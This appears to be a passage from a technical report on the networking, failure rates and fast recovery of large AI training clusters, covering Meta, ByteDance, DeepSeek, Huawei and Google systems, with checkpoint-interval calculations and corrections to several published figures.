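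Sending too little data at a time is also inefficient. A 400-gigabit link carries 50 kilobytes per microsecond. If confirmation takes 100 microseconds to return, the sender needs 5 megabytes in transit to keep the link full. A short link needs much less data in transit, and any extra waits in a switch.

NCCLX therefore splits messages into segments again, without copying them, and limits how many segments can be in transit at once. The limit depends on whether the two GPUs are in the same rack, the same zone, the same building or different buildings. This, together with better load balancing and changes to the switches, reduced the build-up of data in the switches to about a tenth of its level during Llama 3 training.

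When messages are too small, measurements show slow long-distance transfers and nearly empty switches. When too much data is in transit, they show full switches and slowdowns in unrelated traffic as well. Expert parallelism is especially likely to cause this congestion, because many chips may send tokens to the same chip at once. Zhao and colleagues warn that such bursts can delay a gradient exchange on the same network, since RoCE switches have too few queues to separate the two kinds of traffic.

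Some of NCCL's settings apply to all communication in a run, so engineers cannot simply find the best value for each transfer in a small test. Si and colleagues found that a size suited to pipeline traffic can slow down expert traffic.

### Links that slow down without failing

Links break often in large clusters. In one of Infrawaves' clusters, they caused more failures than GPUs did over ten months. With NCCL, a broken link can stop the whole run, although the fix may be as simple as reseating a plug. VCCL prepares a second route through another network card or port. When a link fails, VCCL waits about ten seconds, because many interruptions are brief, and then resumes on the second route from the last piece of data that arrived. After Infrawaves introduced this on its 24,000-GPU cluster, the GPU time lost to link failures fell by nearly 90%.

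A link that slows down is harder to notice. Overheating, damaged optics or transmission errors can slow it for an hour or more without triggering an alarm, and every collective that uses it is delayed. Ordinary network monitors take readings about once per second, while many collectives last a few milliseconds or less.

VCCL measures the speed of groups of consecutive messages instead. It reports a network fault only if the speed falls by more than half and an unusual amount of data is waiting in the network card. The second condition distinguishes a slow network from a slow GPU, because a slow GPU leaves the card with little to send. In tests, VCCL raised an alarm when engineers disturbed the network, but not when they overloaded a GPU or ended the job.

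A slow collective can also have causes outside the network. At one site, communication ran at 30% of its proper speed because an administrator had limited each user to eight CPU cores, too few for the communication software. At another, a wrong fan setting had let a single GPU overheat. Both problems were easy to confirm with standard tools once someone thought to check.

MCCL, a research system from Ferrero and colleagues, is designed to work around slow links automatically. It uses the training traffic to measure the speed between GPUs and calculates a new pattern of transfers when a path deteriorates. On a prototype with eight GPUs in two servers, halving the speed of one path reduced the bandwidth of an all-gather from 74 to 45 gigabytes per second. MCCL switched to a new pattern within 80 milliseconds, which raised the bandwidth to 60 gigabytes per second.

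In simulations of larger clusters, one GPU's network link dropped from 400 to 50 gigabits per second. With MCCL, training was up to 2.85 times as fast as with NCCL for Llama-405B and up to 4.99 times as fast for DeepSeek-V3, which depends more on communication. These figures assume a severe, lasting fault that is promptly reported to the system. Calculating a new all-to-all pattern for groups of 512 GPUs can take tens of seconds. Without a fault, MCCL brought no gain.

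### How DeepSeek worked around weaker links

DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made to comply with US export rules. For AI training, the main change was that Nvidia cut NVLink bandwidth from 900 to 400 gigabytes per second, counting both directions. The H800 is as fast as the H100 at the low-precision arithmetic that AI uses, so DeepSeek could make up for much of the loss by sending less data between chips.

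Zhao and colleagues fitted both the layout and the model to the hardware. They didn't use tensor parallelism in training because it would have depended on the weakened links. Instead they used pipeline and expert parallelism, with a schedule that moves tokens for one micro-batch while the chips process another. Sending tokens to their experts as 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers halved that part of the traffic.

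DeepSeek also restricted the model's choice of experts, which are spread over eight servers, so that each token's eight experts are on at most four of them. If all eight were on different servers, the token would have to cross the slow network between servers eight times. With the restriction, each chosen server receives one copy of the token, and NVLink passes it on to the right GPUs. This moves some of the traffic from the network to NVLink, which even at its reduced speed was about four times as fast.

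The resulting MFU was 43.7%, which is high for a mixture-of-experts model. However, DeepSeek, like Nvidia, compared work done partly in 8-bit arithmetic with the chips' peak 16-bit speed, which raises the figure.

The workarounds had drawbacks. Up to 20 of each GPU's 132 cores were busy with communication, mainly because the software had to coordinate two networks of different speeds. The four-server limit also meant that a token could not always go to its highest-scoring experts.

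Engineering also could not make up for missing chips. DeepSeek's network design had room for 16,384 GPUs, but the company deployed only a little over 2,000, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to policy and regulatory constraints. They also calculate that with 400-gigabit network cards, the model could generate at most about 67 tokens per second for one user. In a rack with 72 closely linked GPUs, the theoretical limit would be about 1,200. The difference also matters for training, because a slower model takes longer to generate its attempts during reinforcement learning.

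### Huawei's very large fast network

Huawei extended the fast network far beyond one server or rack and calls the result a supernode or SuperPoD. In *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, a speech at a Huawei conference, Xu (2025) explained that mainland China will lag in chip manufacturing for a relatively long time, so the company seeks computing power by designing whole systems. The first supernode has 384 Ascend 910C chips and delivers up to 300 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. Each chip therefore has about a third of the peak speed of a GB300, so a run needs more chips, which increases the traffic between them.

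*StrataCL* (2026), which describes a communication library for these machines, reports that the 384 chips occupy 12 racks, each with four servers of eight chips. Two levels of switches connect the chips through a network called Unified Bus. *Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod* (2025) reports that Unified Bus has several times the bandwidth of the supernode's RoCE network.

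With this design, engineers don't have to fit each tensor or expert group inside one server. In *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384*, Zuo, Lin and colleagues (2025) spread the experts of DeepSeek-R1, which has the same structure as V3, over 320 processors, with one expert on each. They were running the model rather than training it, but training also benefits from large expert groups on fast links. A limit like DeepSeek's four servers per token would be much less useful on such a machine.

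The next generation of supernode, based on the Ascend 950, can have up to 8,192 chips. At full size, it takes up 160 cabinets and 1,000 square metres, and 32 of the cabinets contain only communication equipment. Copper cables can connect two cabinets at most, so the rest of the network has to be optical. Xu acknowledged that existing optical links were too unreliable and offered only about a fifth of the necessary bandwidth between cabinets. Huawei redesigned the optical parts and added circuits that detect a fault and switch to another path within about 100 nanoseconds. Huawei says this made the links 100 times as reliable.

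Optical modules also use a lot of electricity. Huawei's design for the next chip, the Ascend 960, puts the optics closer to the processors. In a supernode with 4,096 chips, 5,500 of the new optical units replace 40,000 conventional modules and save more than 550 kilowatts, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026). The conventional design would therefore need about ten modules per chip, and the new one saves more than 130 watts per chip.

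Huawei had deployed more than 1,000 of the 384-chip supernodes by September 2026, and the Ascend 950 version had entered commercial use. 凤凰网科技's *华为昇腾950超节点真机亮相WAIC 2026，1024卡集群部署* (2026) reported that the Ascend 950 machine Huawei first showed publicly that July had 1,024 chips in 16 cabinets, an eighth of the maximum. Larger training runs can join several supernodes, but engineers then have to decide again which traffic should cross the slower links between them.

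## Estimating how often a large run will fail

Every chip added to a run brings more memory modules, cables and power supplies that can break, and in synchronous training the failure of almost any one of them can stop the whole run. Engineers need a rough estimate of how often this will happen to decide how often to save checkpoints, how many spare machines to keep, and whether a run of a given size is practical.

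### From one server to a whole cluster

The usual estimate assumes that servers fail at random, at a constant rate and independently of each other. If each of N servers fails r times per day on average, the cluster has N × r failures per day, so:

mean time between failures = 1 / (N × r)

Doubling the cluster halves the mean time between failures, M, but individual gaps vary a lot around that mean. Under the same assumptions, the chance that a run lasts for time t without stopping is e^(−t/M). If M is three hours, the run has a 15% chance of stopping within the next half hour and a 14% chance of lasting more than six hours.

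The formula also works for a single type of part. Ferrero and colleagues cite an estimate for the links between network cards and switches. Even if each link lasted five years on average, a cluster with 100,000 of them would have a failure in less than half an hour.

An average life of five years may be too pessimistic. In a talk reported by the trade publication Converge Digest, Google's Ryohei Urata put the daily failure rate of optical links in TPU v4 clusters at 0.004%. At that rate, a link would last 68 years on average, and a cluster with 100,000 links would have only one link failure every six hours. Because an estimate built up from parts depends on the accuracy of the figure for each part, engineers prefer to count the interruptions of real runs.

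### The Llama 3 record

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Meta, 2024) gives the best-known count of interruptions in a large training run. During 54 days of pre-training on 16,384 H100 GPUs, the run had 466 interruptions. Of these, 47 were planned, for example to upgrade firmware or change the dataset. The other 419 were unexpected, an average of one every 3.1 hours.

Multiplying this time by the number of GPUs gives about 50,700 GPU-hours per interruption, a rate that is easier to compare between clusters. At that rate, a single GPU would train for almost six years between interruptions, on average.

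Some of the published percentages are wrong. Meta's table attributes 148 of the 419 interruptions to faulty GPUs and lists this as 30.1%, but the correct figure is 35.3%. All GPU-related causes together make up 64%, not the published 58.7%. Data Center Dynamics repeated the 30.1% in its news report.

Another common figure for this run, 2.78 hours, is the average time between all 466 interruptions, including planned ones and software bugs. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) incorrectly gives it as the time between hardware failures.

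### Fewer failures per chip

Salpekar and colleagues report 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day for Meta's later job on about 32,000 GPUs. With eight GPUs per server, that is one interruption per 83,000 GPU-hours, about 1.6 times the interval for Llama 3. The job still stopped slightly more often than the Llama 3 run, about every 2.6 hours, because it used twice as many GPUs.

The two counts may not cover exactly the same kinds of events. Salpekar and colleagues call their 678 interruptions "all" interruptions in one place and "unexpected" ones in another. If the 678 include planned stops, they should be compared with all 466 of Llama 3's interruptions, which makes the improvement 1.8 times.

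The table below compares the main causes. If the later job's 678 interruptions occurred at the reported average rate, its training took about 57 million GPU-hours. The job's rates in the table are based on that estimate.

| Cause | Llama 3: count | Later job: count | Llama 3: per 10 million GPU-hours | Later job: per 10 million GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty GPU (later "faulty GPU compute") | 148 | 50 | 70 | 9 |
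| GPU main memory (HBM) | 72 | 155 | 34 | 27 |
| PCIe devices | not listed | 122 | – | 22 |
| Software bugs | 54 | 48 | 25 | 8 |
| Network switches and cables | 35 | 36 | 16 | 6 |
| Host maintenance | 32 | 42 | 15 | 7 |
| Communication timeouts | 7 | 61 | 3 | 11 |
| Corrupted results | 6 | 37 | 3 | 7 |
| Operating system faults and reboots | not listed | 77 | – | 14 |
| Solid-state drives | 3 | 30 | 1 | 5 |
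| Other | 62 | 20 | 29 | 4 |
| All | 419 | 678 | 197 | 120 |

Faults in GPU computation fell from first place to fourth, and their rate per GPU-hour fell by almost seven eighths. Salpekar and colleagues credit earlier work on specific types of failure and a strict policy of removing GPUs that malfunction.

Part of the drop may come from a change in how faults were labeled. The later table lists some GPUs that reported errors under PCIe devices, the components that plug into a server's internal data connections. But even if all 122 interruptions in that category were GPU faults, the combined rate would be less than half of Llama 3's.

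GPU memory became the leading cause of failures, even though it failed slightly less often per GPU-hour than before, because Meta had fixed so many of the other problems. A failure rate therefore depends on the people who run the cluster as well as on the chips, and a rate from one organisation may be too low for a less experienced one.

### Testing the estimate at 100,000 GPUs

At the per-GPU failure rate of the 32,000-GPU job, a run on 100,000 GPUs would fail every 50 minutes. Salpekar and colleagues give a figure of 18 minutes, which implies a per-GPU rate 2.8 times as high.

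The paper does not explain the difference. It describes the 18 minutes as an estimate from the team's own studies in one passage and as a result of production data in another. The team's only full-scale test, on about 98,000 GPUs, was short. A full day would have been enough to tell the two rates apart, since the 18-minute figure predicts about 80 failures a day and the other predicts about 29.

Larger clusters need more layers of switches and longer cables, which could cause more failures per chip. Switches and cables caused only 5% of interruptions in the 32,000-GPU job, so they would have to fail about 35 times as often per GPU to account for the whole difference.

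An older rate could also explain it. Another Meta paper, *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (2024), examined two clusters that researchers share for jobs of many sizes. One had 6.50 failures per 1,000 servers per day and the other had 2.34. The paper used the formula above to project a failure every 1.8 hours for a job on 16,384 GPUs and every 14 minutes for one on 131,072. It checked the formula only against real jobs on up to about 4,000 GPUs.

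For the 98,304 GPUs in Meta's large test, the rate of 6.50 predicts a failure every 18 minutes, which matches the estimate by Salpekar and colleagues. They do not cite the paper that reports this rate, so the match may be a coincidence. If they did use the rate, their estimate describes an older and less reliable cluster, and is not evidence of whether failures per chip increase with cluster size. The rate from the other research cluster predicts a failure every 50 minutes, the same as for the 32,000-GPU job.

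The difference affects how to train at this scale. Salpekar and colleagues calculated 44% effective training time for ordinary recovery by assuming a failure every 18 minutes. With a failure every 50 minutes, the same calculation gives 80%, as much as they expect from their new recovery method at the higher failure rate. The new method would still help, but ordinary recovery would be far less impractical than they suggest.

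Llama 3's training run on 16,384 GPUs averaged 3.1 hours between unexpected interruptions, compared with the formula's projection of 1.8 hours. Chance can't explain the gap, because a count of n random failures typically varies by about √n, or about 5% for the run's 419 interruptions. The formula may be sound, but a failure rate measured on one cluster can be wrong for another by a factor of two or three, even within the same company.

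### When failures are not independent

Failure rates also change over time. In one of Meta's research clusters, the rate varied between 2.5 and 17.5 failures per 1,000 servers per day. On 100,000 GPUs, that range would mean a failure every 7 to 46 minutes. ByteDance saw failures become more frequent late in two long runs, which Wan and colleagues attributed partly to wear from prolonged training and partly to new code for long texts.

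Some servers fail repeatedly. In Meta's 32,000-GPU job, for example, seven servers caused all the interruptions from corrupted results. Removing a few bad servers can therefore lower the failure rate of the whole cluster, and leaving them in can make a large cluster's chips seem less reliable than most of them are.

Other causes affect many machines at once. A failed switch can disconnect 32 machines in the clusters that Wan and colleagues describe. High temperatures in a server room can cause memory and link errors, according to the survey *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024). Reflection AI had power faults while working on Beam, and its shared storage slowed down or became unreachable several times.

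Such clusters of failures matter most for deciding how many spares to keep. On average, the number of servers under repair equals the number that break per day times the days each repair takes. Meta attributed 78% of Llama 3's unexpected interruptions, or about six per day, to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. *Nonuniform-Tensor-Parallelism* (2025) simulates repairs that take three to five days. If each problem put one server out of service for that long, 18 to 30 servers would be under repair on average, and the run could need many more spares than that in a bad week.

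### Software and people

ByteDance's records look very different from Meta's. Wan and colleagues collected incidents from 778,135 training jobs over three months. They distinguish explicit failures, which produce a clear error message or exit code, from implicit ones, such as jobs that hang. Their automated system, ByteRobust, identified 38,236 explicit and 5,948 implicit failures. The full table has slightly higher counts, with 39,687 explicit and 6,096 implicit failures, plus 9,582 manual restarts.

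| What engineers saw | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| CUDA error | 19,968 | 36.1% |
| Manual restart to change code or data | 9,582 | 17.3% |
| Overloaded CPU | 6,095 | 11.0% |
| CPU out of memory | 5,567 | 10.1% |
| Job hang | 5,506 | 9.9% |
| Full disk or file system error | 5,035 | 9.1% |
| InfiniBand network error | 1,599 | 2.9% |
| Falling MFU or invalid numbers in training | 590 | 1.1% |
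| GPU memory error, missing GPU or broken disk | 311 | 0.6% |
| Other | 1,112 | 2.0% |

In more than a sixth of the incidents, people stopped the run to improve the code or change the data. Overloaded CPUs, full memory and full disks caused another quarter, which better planning or software can often prevent. Clear hardware faults in GPUs and disks made up less than 1%.

ByteDance's hardware was not necessarily far more reliable than Meta's. ByteDance's table lists symptoms, while Meta's tables list causes, and a CUDA error can come from a broken chip or a mistake in a program. ByteDance's table also covers all of its language-model jobs, whereas each of Meta's tables covers one very large job that used well-tested code.

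Wan and colleagues traced 92 incidents in jobs on more than 2,000 GPUs, attributing 45 to infrastructure and 47 to user code. User code caused 41 of the 62 illegal memory accesses, in which a program tries to use memory it shouldn't, and infrastructure caused 21 of the 26 hangs. Engineers who see only the symptom can easily blame the wrong cause, especially when a chip fails just after someone has changed the code.

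In 19 jobs on at least 9,600 GPUs, removing machines that the monitoring had flagged resolved 33% of failures. Retrying alone resolved 23%, which suggests those faults were temporary. Undoing a recent code change resolved 9%.

### Why small runs give misleading rates

Hardware failures increase with the number of machines, but people do not necessarily change the code more often because a cluster is larger. A better estimate therefore has two parts:

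interruptions per day = N × r + c

Here c is the number of stops per day for code changes and planned maintenance. Llama 3's training run had 7.8 unexpected interruptions and 0.9 planned ones per day. At the same rate of unexpected interruptions per GPU, a run on 1,000 GPUs would have about 0.5 per day. If it still had 0.9 planned interruptions per day, most of its stops would be planned.

This probably explains why some small runs were interrupted so often. ByteDance restarted one job on 1,000 GPUs 27 times in ten days because of infrastructure problems and manual changes. At Llama 3's rate of unexpected interruptions, it would have had about five. Training of Meta's earlier OPT model, on 992 A100 GPUs, was interrupted more than 40 times in two weeks. Extrapolating directly from OPT would give a failure every five minutes on 100,000 GPUs.

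Wan and colleagues also list the incidents that their system resolved in two jobs, each on 9,600 GPUs. A dense model had 155 failures and 20 manual restarts in three months. A mixture-of-experts model had 94 failures and 31 manual restarts in one month, so it failed almost twice as often. They explain that expert models need more custom code, which leads to more restarts and more changes that engineers have to undo.

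The table below excludes planned and manual stops where the sources report them separately, and shows what each failure rate would mean for a larger run.

| Cluster | GPU-hours per failure | Predicted gap on 100,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Meta research cluster with the higher rate | 29,500 | 18 minutes |
| Llama 3, 16,384 GPUs | 50,700 | 30 minutes |
| ByteDance expert model, 9,600 GPUs | about 74,000 | 44 minutes |
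| Meta research cluster with the lower rate | 82,000 | 49 minutes |
| Meta's later job, about 32,000 GPUs | 83,000 | 50 minutes |
| ByteDance dense model, 9,600 GPUs | about 134,000 | 80 minutes |

The ByteDance figures could be too favourable, because they include only incidents that ByteRobust resolved.

### Newer racks, TPUs and Ascend

All these rates come from Nvidia's eight-GPU servers, mostly with A100 and H100-generation chips. Newer chips are not necessarily more reliable. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites a finding that an H100 has memory errors 3.2 times as often as an A100. *Nonuniform-Tensor-Parallelism* predicts that racks with 72 linked GPUs will fail more often than eight-GPU servers because they contain more memory and cables, but reports no measurements of them.

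In August 2025, the research firm SemiAnalysis reported that nobody had yet done a large training run on Nvidia's GB200 racks and that engineers were still working to make the racks reliable. Racks of this kind are now used for large runs, but public information mostly covers the types of failure. Reflection AI, for example, traced most NVLink faults on its GB300s to the switches inside the rack, and found that broken network cards made jobs hang instead of crash. The percentages it published cover how it recovered from failures, but not how often they happened.

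*From Detection to Recovery* reports that NVLink errors were the most common fault in a smaller cluster of 504 GPUs, at 29.4%, compared with 1.7% in ByteDance's records. But the 29.4% represents only five of 17 errors, and the paper counts only faults that produce one of Nvidia's hardware error codes.

Google's figures are hard to convert into a rate per chip because the company does not say how many pods it used. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports several hardware interruptions per hour in a run on multiple TPU v5p pods, each with 8,960 chips. Google's software continued on the remaining chips after losing tens of seconds. These adjustments took up about 3.3% of the run, or two minutes per hour, which suggests roughly two to six interruptions per hour. Three per hour would mean one per 12,000 chip-hours with four pods, or one per 30,000 with ten.

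Google also publishes figures for availability, the share of time that a machine is working. This depends on how long repairs take as well as how often the machine fails. A machine with 99.9% availability might fail every 1,000 hours and take one hour to repair, or fail every 2,400 hours and take 2.4 hours. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) identifies the CPU hosts, the ordinary computers that each serve four TPUs, as the main difficulty. A full Ironwood system has 2,304 hosts. If each had 99.9% availability and failed independently, all of them would be working at once only 10% of the time. Google therefore uses optical switches to connect whichever racks are healthy.

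Comparable figures for Huawei's Ascend clusters are hard to find. Huawei says it made its optical links 100 times as reliable, but this cannot be converted into a time between failures without the original failure rate. A developer planning a large Ascend run from public information would have to use a failure rate from Nvidia clusters or measure its own.

Measuring a failure rate to within about 10% takes around 100 failures. At Llama 3's rate per chip, a cluster of 16,384 chips would have that many in 13 days, but a cluster of 1,000 would need seven months.

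## Recovering from a failure quickly

The time a run loses to failures depends on how often they happen and how long each one holds up training. Wan and colleagues found that restarting a run on about 10,000 GPUs often took more than ten minutes, even after engineers had located the fault. ByteDance has since made restarts much faster, and Google and Meta have found ways to keep most of a cluster training during repairs.

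### The steps of a restart

In ordinary synchronous training, one broken chip stops the whole cluster, and the first step in recovering is to detect the failure. The other chips wait for data, as they also would if a chip were only slow, so the communication software allows a set time, often ten minutes by default, before timing out. ByteDance's monitoring checks the hardware directly and detects a lost GPU within 10 seconds and a crashed network card within 30.

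The run then needs a replacement server. At Meta, handing all the GPUs back to the scheduler and asking for a new set can take five minutes, according to Salpekar and colleagues. Keeping a few spare servers ready removes most of this delay.

Next, the GPUs have to set up their network connections again. With Meta's own communication software, this took 17 seconds on 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds on 98,000, so six times as many GPUs needed about twelve times as long. Si and colleagues report that training startup on 96,000 GPUs is up to 11 times as fast with this software as with NCCL.

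Each server also has to start its programs, pass a health check and load its part of the checkpoint. In Meta's tests, this took about the same time at every cluster size. The first training step can then take several minutes instead of the usual 20 seconds, because the software compiles some of its code and prepares the next batches of data. After that, the cluster still has to repeat the steps it had completed since the last checkpoint.

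At 100,000 GPUs, the sequence from finding a replacement to finishing the first training step took up to 10 minutes, even after Meta's engineers had worked hard to shorten it. Tests at this size are so expensive that Meta could not repeat them to average out random variation.

### How often to save

Frequent checkpoints reduce the work a failure destroys, but each save can hold up training. Suppose that each save stops training for a time c, that the run saves at intervals of t, and that the mean time between failures is M. Saving takes up a share c/t of the time. A failure is equally likely at any point between two saves, so it destroys t/2 of work on average:

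share of time lost = c/t + t/(2M)

A longer interval reduces the first term and increases the second. The sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives the rule for how often to save:

t = √(2 × c × M)

Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling* derives this rule for AI clusters and traces it to a 1974 publication by Young. If a save takes 30 seconds and failures occur every three hours, a run should save every 13 minutes and will lose about 7% of its time. If failures occur every 18 minutes, it should save every 4 minutes and will lose about 24%. The rule is an approximation and works best when saves are much shorter than the gaps between failures, but it is still close in the second example.

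Saves can be much faster than 30 seconds. Epoch AI estimates that Meta's storage system could take in a checkpoint of Llama 3's largest model in about 2.4 seconds. At that speed, the best interval between saves would have been about 4 minutes, with 2.1% of training time lost.

### Why faster saving is not enough

The formula leaves out the time spent restarting. If each restart takes time R, the run loses a further fraction R/M of its time, however often it saves. The table shows each loss separately for a 10-minute restart.

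| Failure every | Saving and repeated work, 30-second save | Saving and repeated work, 0.3-second save | Restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | 7% | 0.7% | 6% |
| 18 minutes | 24% | 2.4% | 56% |

If a cluster failed every 18 minutes, it would train for only 8 of those minutes, even if saving were instant. That is 44% of the time, the figure Salpekar and colleagues calculated for 100,000 GPUs.

The true figure would be lower, because the calculation omits the time needed to notice the failure and repeat lost work. Meta's new system saves a checkpoint to permanent storage every 100 steps, or about every 33 minutes. If a run had to go back to such a checkpoint after each failure, it would have only a 16% chance of reaching the next checkpoint without another failure.

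### How ByteDance shortened the restart

ByteRobust keeps spare servers on warm standby. Each one has already passed its checks and installed the training software, and it stays in a low-power state until it is needed. Wan and colleagues estimate each server's daily chance of failing, calculate how many are likely to fail at once, and keep enough spares to cover 99% of cases. For a job on 1,024 servers, that meant only four spares. If a failed switch disconnects 32 servers, ByteRobust uses the spares it has and requests only the rest from the scheduler. In tests, restarting with standbys was up to 10.87 times as fast as resubmitting the entire job.

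Many stops happen because engineers want to change the code. ByteRobust makes these changes on the same servers, without rebuilding their software environment. This took 46 to 65 seconds in tests on 2,048 to 16,384 GPUs, compared with 454 to 768 seconds for resubmitting the job. Keeping the same servers also makes later problems easier to diagnose, since a new fault is less likely to come from a server that has just joined. Updates that are not urgent wait for the next failure, so that one restart covers both the repair and the update. If no failure occurs within a set period, such as 24 hours, the updates are applied anyway.

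Backups are kept in the memory and on the local disks of the training servers, which avoids slow transfers from remote storage. Each GPU sends its backup to a GPU that shares none of its tensor, pipeline or data-parallel groups, because ByteRobust sometimes removes a whole pipeline group when it can't quickly tell which member is faulty. In a job on 9,600 GPUs, such a group might have eight servers. If the members held each other's backups, removing the group would destroy both copies.

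ByteRobust can save after every step, so a failure loses at most about one step of work. It splits the backup into small pieces and sends them when training isn't using the network. In tests, each save paused training for 0.04 seconds or less, and the total slowdown was under 0.9%. Saving at every step with the Megatron framework's ordinary method paused training for 7 to 13 seconds each time and cut its speed by more than half. These tests ran on Nvidia's L20 GPUs, in a different cluster from ByteDance's main training jobs.

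ByteRobust reached up to 97% effective training time during a three-month production job on 9,600 GPUs. A loss of 3% over three months is about 65 hours, or about 22 minutes for each of the 175 failures and manual restarts that ByteDance recorded for this job. Since a prepared restart takes far less time than that, much of the loss probably came from finding out what had gone wrong.

*FFTrainer* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar system from Tsinghua University. It cut recovery time from 994 seconds to 29 on 128 GPUs and saved the training state after every step with less than 3% overhead. About 800 seconds of the 965-second reduction came from preparing the software environment in advance, as ByteDance does with its standbys.

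FFTrainer also shortens the remaining steps. Normally, the number that the network assigns to a GPU determines which part of the model it loads, so loading has to wait for the connections. FFTrainer assigns each GPU its part separately, so the two steps can overlap. It also sets up only the few connections between servers that each GPU needs. The tests used a cluster of gaming GPUs, and the case for larger clusters is based on calculations.

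### Keeping the healthy replicas running

Even a one-minute restart stops every chip in the cluster. Meta's FT-HSDP, a fault-tolerant form of data parallelism, restarts only the replica that contains the broken chip while the others keep training.

The main obstacle was the gradient exchange, the only collective that connects all the replicas. NCCL fixes the list of participants when training starts, and the GPUs control the exchange. GPUs are good at moving and adding data but poorly suited to complicated logic, such as handling different kinds of errors. Removing a participant therefore meant restarting every participant's connections.

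Meta's engineers wrote a replacement, the fault-tolerant all-reduce, in which CPUs make these decisions and GPUs handle the data. The CPUs track which replicas are healthy, close connections to a failed one and open new connections when it returns. If a partner stops responding, the software retries without it. If a GPU's own network card is broken, the software shuts down that GPU's program, because retrying would waste time. In tests with 2 to 16 GPUs, the exchange ranged from 7% slower to 3% faster than NCCL. It used two of each GPU's 132 cores, compared with four for NCCL.

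A failure in the middle of an exchange can leave some GPUs with the finished sum and others without it. One GPU in each replica acts as leader and checks whether the rest have the complete result. If they all do, the replica updates its parameters. Otherwise, it discards the gradients and repeats the step. Each replica makes this check independently, so some may fall a step behind. They catch up in the same way as a replica returning from repair.

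### Rejoining with a zero gradient

A returning replica has to catch up with the others while they keep training. In most systems with replicas, the returning one would have to do all the work it missed, or the others would have to wait. Salpekar and colleagues found a simpler method that takes advantage of how training works.

Suppose the returning replica copies the state the healthy replicas had at the end of step 99 while they train step 100. It does no training during that step. When all the replicas add up their gradients, it contributes zeros, which leave the sum unchanged, and receives the same sum as the others. It then applies the same update to the same parameters, so it ends step 100 with an identical model and can train step 101 normally.

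Returning GPUs avoid a delay only if they finish copying in less than one step, or about 20 seconds. They therefore copy from the memory of healthy servers instead of from storage, and the software spreads the requests among those servers. The data travels over a separate network so it does not slow training. The copies are consistent because a healthy replica's parameters do not change until the end of the step.

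The system records each replica's position in the training data after every step, so a returning replica continues from where it stopped and does not skip any text. Checkpoints in permanent storage are still necessary in case the whole cluster goes down.

Dividing the cluster into more replicas reduces the loss from each failure, but each replica must fit a complete copy of the model on fewer GPUs. Meta settled on 10 to 20 replicas and moved some of the optimizer state to CPU memory to free space on the GPUs.

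The engineers built a tool that uses CPUs to simulate a training run on 100,000 GPUs. It showed that the replicas would need 9 seconds to agree on which of them were healthy. The engineers cut this to 0.7 seconds before the GPUs were available, and the step later took the same time on the real cluster. Such tools let engineers practise part of this work without a huge cluster, although they can't reveal faults in the code that runs on GPUs.

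### From 44% to 80%

Salpekar and colleagues tested FT-HSDP once at full scale, with 12 replicas of 8,192 GPUs each in four buildings. When they shut down a replica, the others stopped for about three minutes. The engineers had expected about a minute and a half, including 60 seconds to detect the failure and 20 to repeat the step. A system that smooths sudden changes in power use added 45 seconds, and a software bug added another 45. When the replica returned, its slow first step and some waiting delayed the others by another 100 seconds.

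The total was therefore nearly five minutes. The published figure of about three minutes assumes that fixes for the two 45-second delays work, which Meta had not yet been able to confirm at full scale.

If a failure occurs every 18 minutes, a three-minute stop leaves 15 minutes of training, or 83%. The published figure is 80% because one of the 12 replicas is still missing for part of that time. A full repair takes 10 minutes. The cluster stands still for 3 of them, runs with 11 replicas for 7, and then runs at full strength for 8:

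effective training time = (8 + 7 × 11/12) / 18 = 80%

(The paper misprints 11/12 as 11/18, which would give 68%, but its final result is correct.) The same calculation gives about 72% with the delays measured in the test.

At the lower rate of one failure every 50 minutes, FT-HSDP would reach 93%, compared with 80% for ordinary recovery. On 100,000 GPUs, that difference would still be equivalent to 13,000 chips.

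### Whether missing replicas harm the model

When a replica is missing, each step uses less text than planned, which could affect how well the model learns. Meta tested this on 256 GPUs with mixture-of-experts models that use three billion parameters per token, trained on 500 billion tokens. The engineers removed one or three replicas at a time, for up to 4,000 steps. They compared prediction errors and scores on coding, reasoning, mathematics and general text with those of an uninterrupted run.

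Training fluctuated more after failures, especially when three replicas were missing, but the results returned to the level of the uninterrupted run. The engineers could reduce the fluctuations by multiplying the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, by the square root of the share of healthy replicas. With 11 of 12 replicas healthy, this lowers the learning rate by about 4%.

The full-scale test used a model with several trillion parameters and was too short to measure the model's final quality. Salpekar and colleagues acknowledge that small tests may not predict what happens at full scale, but point out that almost nobody can afford repeated runs of that size.

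The pattern of failures also differed. The harshest setting described had two long failures in 11,000 steps, whereas 100,000 GPUs with a failure every 18 minutes would have about 200 short ones. The experiment therefore provides better evidence about long absences than about replicas that constantly leave and return.

### Loosely synchronised training

FT-HSDP still makes the replicas exchange gradients at every step, as does the software that let Google's Gemini 2.5 run continue on its remaining chips. A more radical option is to let the replicas train separately for a while and combine their results later. In DiLoCo, a method from Google DeepMind, each group of chips trains its own copy of the model for many steps. A second optimizer then uses the average change in the copies' parameters to update a shared model.

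The original method still required all the groups to wait for each other whenever they synchronised. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It divides the parameters into 24 fragments. At every step, a central program running on CPUs collects one fragment from the available groups, combines the versions and sends back the result. Versions from groups that have processed more text get more weight. The chips keep training in the meantime, so a failure in one group does not stop the others.

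The central program can continue with a single group, but it waits briefly for others if there is time. In a test with chips of different speeds, this wait raised the average score on image tasks from 25.7 to 37.0 without leaving any chips idle. The score was 37.6 when all groups waited for each other.

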